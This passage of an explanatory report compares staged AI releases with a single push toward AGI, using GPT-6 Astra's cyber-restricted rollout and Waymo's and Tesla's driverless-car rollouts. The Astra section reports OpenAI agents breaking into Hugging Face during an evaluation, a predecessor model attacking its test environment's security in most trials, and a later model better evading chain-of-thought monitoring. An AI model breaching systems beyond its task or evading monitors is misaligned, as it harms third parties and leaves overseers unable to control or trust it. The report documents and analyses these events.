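A release also affects people who never use the product. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in interest and spending on AI, brought OpenAI capital and helped turn it into a product company. None of this depended on whether progress is continuous, so he thinks OpenAI looked for the effects of ChatGPT in the wrong place. Competitors can also learn from a released model by training their own models on its answers (distillation) or working out how its makers built it. Once companies get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, any one company will find it harder to wait.

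The objection is serious because OpenAI releases in steps to give the world time to adapt, and the releases could shorten that time. Suppose a dangerous system is five steps away. If developers work quietly and each step takes two years, the world has ten years to prepare, but with little direct experience of AI. If public releases attract so much money that each step takes one year, the world has only five years, but with a real system to study in each. The second course is better only if one year of preparation with experience is worth more than two years without it. That may well be true for writing school policies, but the extra five years could matter more for the difficult research problem of controlling a superhuman system.

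In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the effects that could shift the balance against release, and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance shifted. But it didn't say how it would measure such a race, and a company in the middle of one has strong reasons not to recognize it. The Decoder observed that learning from products fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

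The best reply is that holding back a release might not slow anyone down. A rival could release first, and the cautious laboratory would then lose the experience and the income without giving the world any extra time. This defence depends on how close the rivals are, so it was weaker for the first successful chatbot than it is for a new model in a crowded market.

Restraint can also set a precedent. In April 2026, both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were preparing to give models with strong hacking abilities to a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A limited release leaves fewer outsiders able to distil the model and attracts less public attention, though investors can still notice it. Altman and Pachocki concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape, and they want an international organisation that could help slow frontier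 development when needed. In effect, they admit that a developer's own release policy can't control the pace.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra strained the method more than any earlier product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the first the company had given a model.

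A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In one expert assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

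OpenAI responded by separating the general model from its most dangerous skill and giving them to different people, rather than withholding Astra from the public.

| Who | What they could use | When |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of alpha testers | Advanced cybersecurity work | At launch |
| Organisations in the Daybreak programme | The general model, with common cyber-defence tasks for approved customers | 3 September |
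| Business customers, and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month | The general model, trained to refuse harmful cyber requests | From 4 September |
| Plus and Enterprise customers, and developers who build on the model | The same | Announced for the days after 3 September |
| More defenders, through the Daybreak Blue tier | Advanced defensive work | After the alpha testers |

Fortune (2026) described the limits on the Daybreak version, and Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it reached Business and Pro customers a day after the launch. The rollout was still new on 13 September, when Parvez (2026) explained in *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* where subscribers would find it.

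After Astra's general release, OpenAI monitored every use in which the model operated other software, looking for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. If the monitor paused a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user might have to review the action before Astra continued. If developers were using Astra through their own software, the task stopped. Astra was also stricter about what it refused for accounts that OpenAI considered risky. The company warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Business customers could add other limits, such as a list of approved websites, and OpenAI suggested that they start with tight limits and then loosen them.

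The safeguards had improved since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems rather than solve a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI based the simulation on a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. So one of the lessons behind Astra came from an internal failure that customers had no part in revealing. Six days after the launch, OpenAI cautioned in a note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

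The rollout only partly followed a staged approach, in which each release depends on passing checks at the stage before. OpenAI held Astra back in August until it had stronger safeguards, and it firmly restricted access to the advanced cyber functions. But customers seem to have received the general model simply in turn. Business and Pro customers began to get access one day after the Daybreak organisations, and OpenAI could hardly have learned much in that time.

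### Changes since October 2026

Access for general use has since widened, while the restrictions on cyber capabilities remain. In October OpenAI extended GPT-6 to everyone who uses ChatGPT, which the company says is more than 1.2 billion people a week. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reported that in ordinary chats, paying customers received a model called Sol and free users one called Luna, rather than Astra.

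On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as simulated attacks. Other approved Red customers were to get access over the following weeks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Mozilla could start fixing Firefox before the model became widely available, which is the kind of adaptation that releasing in steps is meant to allow.

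The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that some security researchers think the restrictions on Daybreak Blue now put defenders at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an openly available model and strip out its safeguards. OpenAI can slow access only to its own models, so restricting a release becomes less useful as open models improve.

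OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after the launch of Astra. Webtekno reported in *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* that developers and Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education customers all got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day. It was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company with admitting this. He was much less happy that the new model evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and he doubted that OpenAI had a plan to reverse the trend.

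UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, describes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password from a simulated company network. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours and for about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while OpenAI's earlier models had always failed. The simulated network had no security staff monitoring it, and the public version of the model has tighter restrictions. But Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, had expected the network to stay secure for months. His team had spent five months building it, about twice the time between the two Astra releases.

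## The case for a single push

A company that releases its models in steps learns from its users, but it also has to keep them happy, match its competitors' prices and build the features the market wants. Supporters of a single push would put that effort into general intelligence. Some expect a general system to do the research for every field, and others think general methods always outperform specialized ones in the end. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, says products distract from safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that whoever reaches general intelligence first could gain a decisive advantage. These arguments are independent, and some conflict.

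### One system to do the research for every field

DeepMind's early aim, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, sums up the leverage argument. A team that builds AGI can use it as a researcher on driving, heating, medicine and the next AGI, while a team that builds a driving system can use it only for driving.

Whether this is a bargain depends on how many fields there are. Suppose that AI for one field costs $10 billion to develop from scratch but only $1 billion with an AGI's help, and that the AGI itself costs $500 billion. For n fields, the single push is cheaper when

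500 + n < 10n,

which requires at least 56 fields. A government that only wanted better buses and hospitals would waste its money on AGI, but one that wanted to automate a whole economy would save a great deal.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate how widely such a system could spread. The laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg is one of the co-authors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware multiplies by about 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, these figures give a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. After ten years at this rate, firms could run more copies of an AI than there are people for every copy that runs today. Even if spending stopped growing, the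 computing cost of a fixed job would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

An AGI could work on AI research, and this recursive self-improvement could make the growth rate itself rise, which is called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues caution that obstacles in real systems usually slow such growth long before it becomes extreme, and that nobody knows when obstacles would slow it in AI research.

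The best objection to the leverage argument is that it assumes research is what holds each field back. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this objection when they say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials and approval. An AGI that did the research 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over six. But if the AGI took five years to build, patients would wait about eleven years, a year longer than if ordinary researchers had started at once. The AGI would still save time over several generations of drugs.

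The falling costs also weaken the case for waiting. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap computing to spread the abilities of today's models across the economy even if the best models stop improving. Developers could then get much of the benefit by applying existing systems to one field after another.

AI that speeds up research can also speed up harmful research. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people in nearly every field, including weapons. He meant the post as a warning.

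### General methods and general systems

A general system's leverage depends on how well it does specialized tasks, and Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives a reason to expect it to do them well. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which makes building their own knowledge into a program the obvious way to improve it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

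Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision among the fields where this has happened. In chess, programmers spent years writing down what good players know about pawns and king safety, but computers became champions mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Matuschak thinks the lesson is unpopular because researchers enjoy getting results from their own understanding of a problem.

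An advantage from handwritten rules can disappear quickly. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, if a team's rules were worth a fivefold increase in computing, a rival without them would catch up in roughly 14 months. The team could run its own rules on the newer computers, so it loses only if the rules get in the way of learning, which they often do. For example, a fixed rule that a queen is worth nine pawns may make it hard for a chess program to learn when to give up its queen.

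Sutton's lesson is about which methods work, but the case for a single push also needs a claim about which systems to build. AlphaZero learned chess by a very general method, and the result was still a game-playing program. A car maker can follow Sutton's advice by letting its software learn from driving data instead of writing a rule for every roundabout, and still only ever build software that drives.

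In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described how a general method could lead to a general system. Language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict vast amounts of text, and more pre-training makes a model better at more or less everything. If that continued, it would produce a general system without anyone having to choose a field. But Sutskever expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build general intelligence. He also said that a superintelligence could be both useful and narrow, and that competition would push firms to specialise.

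The best objection to applying Sutton's lesson everywhere is that his examples share features that other problems lack. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems the lesson holds for. A computer can play a million games of Go against itself without hurting anyone, and the rules decide who won. Medicine allows far fewer trials because they can harm patients, and doctors may disagree about which treatments worked. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, report a similar objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, that developers can raise a system's score on a narrow task with enough data or practice without making it better at unfamiliar ones.

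General models have become much more capable since Sutton wrote. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results support Sutton, but a computer can check much of the work in mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence about a system that runs a hospital ward.

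### A laboratory without products

Even someone who agreed entirely with Sutton could build a general system and sell early versions of it. Safe Superintelligence advised against this in its founding statement of June 2024, promising "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Its business model was supposed to protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. The company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

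Sutskever had seen the alternative at OpenAI, which turned towards products and revenue after ChatGPT's success. This reportedly left him and his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. In the 2025 interview, he called the market a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs.

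He also argued that a company without products gets more research for its money. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals, but those rivals spend much of their computing on serving customers and need engineers, sales staff and researchers to work on product features. Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI splits this money among many projects, and that showing that a new idea works doesn't require the largest computer. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment.

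Safe Superintelligence has been secretive. JNS reported that in 2025 the company had about 20 employees, whom it discouraged from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and that job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking box. Meta offered to buy the company that year. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross, then the company's chief executive, left for Meta.

In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence and would give it access to chips that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said Safe Superintelligence had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The company still described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory, but it had released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Singh, in *What are AI neolabs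 and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites total funding of $8 billion for the company, including $5 billion from NVIDIA. Singh also reports that founders set up 29 research-first laboratories in two years, and that fewer than 35% had a commercial product.

The focus argument assumes that investors will be more patient than customers, but they may not be. In August 2026, Globes reported that some of Safe Superintelligence's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor had promised a language model within days, but it had not appeared by early December.

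The argument also depends on researchers being able to find the important dangers without users. Patel told Sutskever that he couldn't think of another field of engineering where people had made something safer mostly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and serious bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them.

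Sutskever said he had come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because even most AI researchers can't imagine a very powerful system until they see one. Asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said it might change course because superintelligence could well take a long time (he expected 5 to 20 years), or because the world would benefit from having powerful AI in use.

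A laboratory without customers can still learn from its own failures, as OpenAI did from the Hugging Face break-in. But internal tests don't reliably show what millions of strangers will do with a system. Safe Superintelligence's secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities. NVIDIA says it obtained rare access to the research before investing, but as an investor and supplier it is hardly independent.

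### A single push can end in a gradual release

A laboratory can develop general intelligence in a single push and still release it gradually. Sutskever told Patel that he would release even a straight-shot superintelligence gradually, and that the two plans differ mainly in "the first thing that you get out of the door". A laboratory could work in private for eight years, then give its system to ten hospitals, wait a year and add a hundred more. It would have stage gates, as a company that had sold chatbots all along would, but its first users would meet a far more powerful system, whose first mistakes could do more harm.

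Conversely, a company that has sold weaker models for years can develop a much stronger one internally and then release it to everyone on the same day.

Sutskever's idea of superintelligence complicates gradual release. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel pointed out that copies could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do. The result might amount to a superintelligence even if no copy improved its own software. A hospital that tested such a system in January would have a different one by June, so it would have to keep testing. The home heating controller described earlier changes mainly when its maker updates it, so the maker learns much more when it passes a gate.

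### Getting there first

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for haste in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AGI to automate AI research and compress about ten years of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China, through a government-led project with far tighter security. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down at the critical moment to work on safety.

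The argument works only if a small lead in AGI grows into a large lead in superintelligence before rivals catch up by copying, stealing or rediscovering the method. The leader must also be able to turn a capable system into actual power within that time. Aschenbrenner's safety argument also assumes that the leader will be willing to give up some of the lead.

The strongest objection is that power may depend on how widely people use a technology, which its inventor has little control over. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who put adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about half, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he still occasionally came across companies among the top 100 that used no AI coding agents. If AGI arrived in one country and businesses there took ten years to reorganise around it, another country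 could build its own two years later and still benefit sooner by adopting it faster.

Sutskever doubts that one company would keep the gains. When one firm has made an advance in AI, others have scrambled to produce something similar and pushed prices down, and he expects this to continue. Rivals would learn from the first release that something different was possible, even if they couldn't see how the system worked. Patel objected that the first company with a system that learns like a person could put a copy into every job in the economy before anyone else began. Sutskever called this a valid argument and had only a "strong intuition" that events would go differently.

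Slow adoption is a better answer to Aschenbrenner's economic claim than to his military one. If ordinary firms took up AI slowly, that would limit how rich the leader became, but the leader might still become dangerous, because an army can use a new cyberweapon without waiting for thousands of businesses to reorganise. The AI Futures Project pointed out that AI laboratories don't have to wait for anyone else either.

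The urgency argument is also hard to reconcile with the focus argument. Safe Superintelligence stayed out of the market to escape a race, and wrote in its founding statement that it wants to "scale in peace". A laboratory that believed a lead of a year or two would decide a war could hardly do the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* rejects a race with a "sole winner" and proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each agreed level of capability.

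### Laboratories that sell products while aiming at AGI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all aim at AGI or something beyond it, whatever they call it, and they sell or give away what they have built so far. Their approach is neither purely a single push nor purely domain-by-domain development. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, so investors are still paying for much of its work towards AGI.

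A company's products can affect how it describes its aim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while Google's definition refers to most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan argue that such definitions focus attention on particular abilities and help justify each company's business. A laboratory with nothing to sell has less reason to fit its definition to products, but it may well choose one that suits its investors.

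Companies that sell AI also apply the leverage argument to their own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warned prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that the company went public later that month, just after releasing a new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

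## How driverless cars were introduced

Waymo and Tesla both set out to remove the human driver, but they staged the work in opposite ways. Waymo, which began as a Google project, worked in a small area until its cars could drive there with nobody at the wheel, then enlarged the area. Tesla sold customers a system that would help them drive almost anywhere as long as they kept watching the road, and later tried to remove the need to watch. Of the five limits on a stage, Waymo mainly loosened the limit on where the car works, and Tesla the limit on how much the car decides alone.

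### Google's trial with its own staff

Google had first planned to do roughly what Tesla did. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employee volunteers from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. They merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention and knew a camera was filming them.

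The employees who volunteered to try the system loved it, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But one man, in a car travelling at 65 mph, turned round to look for his laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that videos from 2013 show other employees putting on makeup and napping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company gave up on systems that hand control back to a driver.

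Waymo also cited research on how long people need to take back control. A Virginia Tech study put it at five to eight seconds. In a study by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it would travel 145 to 230 metres in five to eight seconds and nearly 500 metres in 17. Even after taking the wheel, the driver may not know what the surrounding traffic is doing.

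The trial was weak as an experiment. Waymo didn't report how many volunteers looked away or for how long, and it has since competed with companies that sell driver assistance. But the result would have surprised few people who had studied automation in factories.

### The handover problem

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the same difficulty 30 years earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Plant designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Operators therefore had to check the work of a machine that had been installed because it did the job better than a person.

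Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Skills also fade without practice, so an experienced operator may have lost them after years of monitoring. That operator takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

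Some obvious remedies for inattention work badly. Managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reminding drivers to keep a hand on the wheel has a similar weakness, because they can keep it there while thinking about something else.

These problems get worse as the automation gets better. Suppose a driving system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles. The driver learns to expect trouble and misses only one mistake in 1,000, so an uncorrected mistake happens every 100,000 miles. The next version makes one mistake every 1,000 miles. The driver relaxes and now misses one in 50, so an uncorrected mistake happens every 50,000 miles. The car is now twice as dangerous, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. If a later version makes one mistake every five million miles, the driver can sleep and the car is still 50 times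 safer than the first version with an alert driver.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a middle stage can be more dangerous than either end. But if the driver of the second version missed only one mistake in 200, the car would be twice as safe as before. Safety depends on whether the driver's attention falls faster than the car's error rate, and a company can influence this by choosing who supervises. Waymo went through the middle stage with trained test drivers in its cars for years, and avoided selling that stage to the public. Paid supervisors can still fail, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

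Bainbridge also proposed a design rule. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure can develop within seconds, the automatic response must be reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A Level 4 car follows this rule because it has to reach a safe stop without help. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), a reassessment in an engineering journal, proposed further research on the problems she raised.

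### Waymo's gates

Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009 with the goal of driving ten 100-mile routes without interruption. On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through the suburbs of Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. This was a demonstration, and the public in Phoenix could not order a driverless ride until five years later. The dates below come mostly from Waymo's own timeline and announcements.

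| Date | Who could ride | Where | Driver at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google's own team | Test routes | Yes |
| April 2017 | Invited members of the public | Phoenix area | Yes |
| November 2017 | Nobody at first, as these were test drives | Part of the Phoenix area | No |
| December 2018 | Hundreds of earlier testers, as customers | Phoenix area | Yes, at first |
| Summer 2019 | A few hundred invited riders | Phoenix area | No |
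| October 2020 | Anyone | Phoenix area | No |
| 2022 | Employees, invited testers and people from a waiting list | San Francisco | No |
| 2023 | Employees | Los Angeles | No |
| 2024 | Anyone | San Francisco and Los Angeles | No |
| November 2025 | A growing number of public riders | Freeways in three areas | No |

Removing the driver in November 2017 was the largest step. Waymo (2017) said it had prepared with 3.5 million miles on public roads in 20 cities, more than 20,000 staged tests on a private track, and a simulator in which the software drove over 10 million miles a day. The cars also had backup steering, brakes, power and computers. But the company didn't say what test results would have led it to keep the driver, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the cars had passed.

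The invited riders gave Waymo feedback, but the public learned little from them. Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that they had signed agreements not to discuss their rides. According to Bloomberg, their rides without safety drivers began in the summer of 2019, although Waymo had mentioned giving some fully driverless rides in December 2018.

Waymo repeated parts of this sequence whenever it enlarged the operational design domain. Employees were the first to ride without a driver in Los Angeles, and they tried the service at San Francisco's airport before the public did. Employees and their guests rode on freeways for more than a year before paying customers did, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Success on the streets of Phoenix therefore led to a trial in the next place rather than a full service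 there.

Later steps came faster. In January 2023, Waymo passed one million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. In May 2024, it was selling about 50,000 rides a week. It opened Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By that autumn it operated in 15 US markets and had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, though other reports from the same months count 13 or 14 markets.

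California's regulator publishes more detailed figures for that state, which the companies submit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used them to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet, but a recall in June covered nearly 3,900 vehicles, and more than 1,000 were operating in Los Angeles in November.

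Google's plan in 2012 put freeways near the start, with a driver on hand. They were an easy place to begin because they have no crossings and few pedestrians. Waymo left driverless freeway travel until near the end of its plan. Without a driver, the car has to handle every rare event at high speed, and stopping in a lane is itself dangerous. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

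Waymo has not yet mastered freeway driving. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because of trouble in construction zones and resumed them in July. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, after three of them had entered an active construction zone and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company was still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

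Because Waymo had added freeways separately, it could move them back to an earlier stage without closing the service. A customer in San Francisco could still take a driverless car across town. A company that had launched on streets and freeways together could also have dropped the freeways, but it would have had less experience running the service without them.

### Tesla's gates

Tesla put its Autopilot system into customers' cars in 2015 and later sold a more ambitious version, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Both are Level 2 systems, so the customer has to supervise, an arrangement Google had rejected.

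Tesla's customers pay for the cars and the software, and they drive the cars on roads and in weather that a test fleet would seldom encounter. Tesla can therefore learn from far more unusual situations than a company with a few hundred cars in Phoenix. But it relies on ordinary drivers, with no training in supervision, to catch mistakes that become rarer with every update.

Removing those supervisors took a separate series of stages. In June 2025 Tesla opened a Robotaxi service in Austin to invited customers, using Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Tesla counts its miles without a monitor from 22 January 2026, but the monitors did not all leave at once. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Tesla had been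 running Model Ys without supervision in Dallas since April.

The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, came next. Tesla held an invitation-only event in Austin on 3 September 2026 and opened the car to the public shortly afterwards. Federal safety officials began an investigation a day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Public rides in Dallas followed on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). By then Model Y Robotaxis were running round the clock in eight cities. If the Cybercab proves unreliable, Tesla can't return to an earlier stage by putting a driver back at the wheel, as it can with the Model Y.

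Texas publishes a register of the vehicles each company may run without a driver. Tesla had 42 on it in late May 2026 and 1,302 on 10 November, five more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* put Tesla's total at 1,556 on 25 November. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported that the number of Cybercabs alone reached 1,107 after a record day on 26 November. If the number of Model Ys was still 734, Tesla then had about 1,840 registered cars in the state. Waymo had 1,321 in mid-November.

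However, a registered car may be parked in a lot. Hale found that riders had logged only 518 different Cybercabs. The gap in miles driven was also far larger than the gap in registrations. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla at one million unsupervised miles in September, with Waymo about 200 million miles ahead.

Tesla may have grown fast in Texas because its years of supervised driving had prepared the software for many cities at once. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said there was "no fundamental reason" for limiting the Cybercab to Austin. Tesla also began driving without monitors more than five years after Waymo had opened to the public in Phoenix, so it had newer AI methods and passengers who had already heard of robotaxis. Comparing the two companies' histories can't show how much each of these factors contributed. Although Tesla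 had started with supervised driving everywhere, it still had to remove the supervisor one city at a time.

Tesla may also soon expand the use of its driverless cars by selling them to customers. It has invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, and aims to make the first deliveries in December. The first cars will go to owners in the Texas cities where Robotaxi already operates, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

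### California's permits

Waymo and Tesla chose many of their own conditions for moving to the next stage, but California also sets some by law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has allowed driverless testing and deployment since April 2018. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and a company has to obtain them in that order. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

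The California DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026 and has been phasing them in, with important parts in force since 1 July. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company that makes driverless cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. For heavy vehicles, each requirement is 500,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

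The mileage requirement is a low bar on its own. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* equates a million miles with over 80 years of driving by an average American, so 50,000 miles is about four years. Many poor drivers go that long without a serious crash. A company with 50 cars that each drove 100 miles a day could finish a phase in ten days. Driving 50,000 miles can reveal frequent failures, but the evidence about rare and severe ones has to come from the safety case.

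The rules also give officials more ways to act after a company has its permit. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. The DMV can limit how many vehicles operate, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather.

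A regulator that can only grant or revoke permits may hesitate to shut down a service that thousands of people use. Smaller restrictions are easier to impose. In November the DMV restricted Waymo to surface streets rather than revoking its permit. Before it lets the cars back on freeways, it wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV may also revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", which the regulations don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

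### Britain and China

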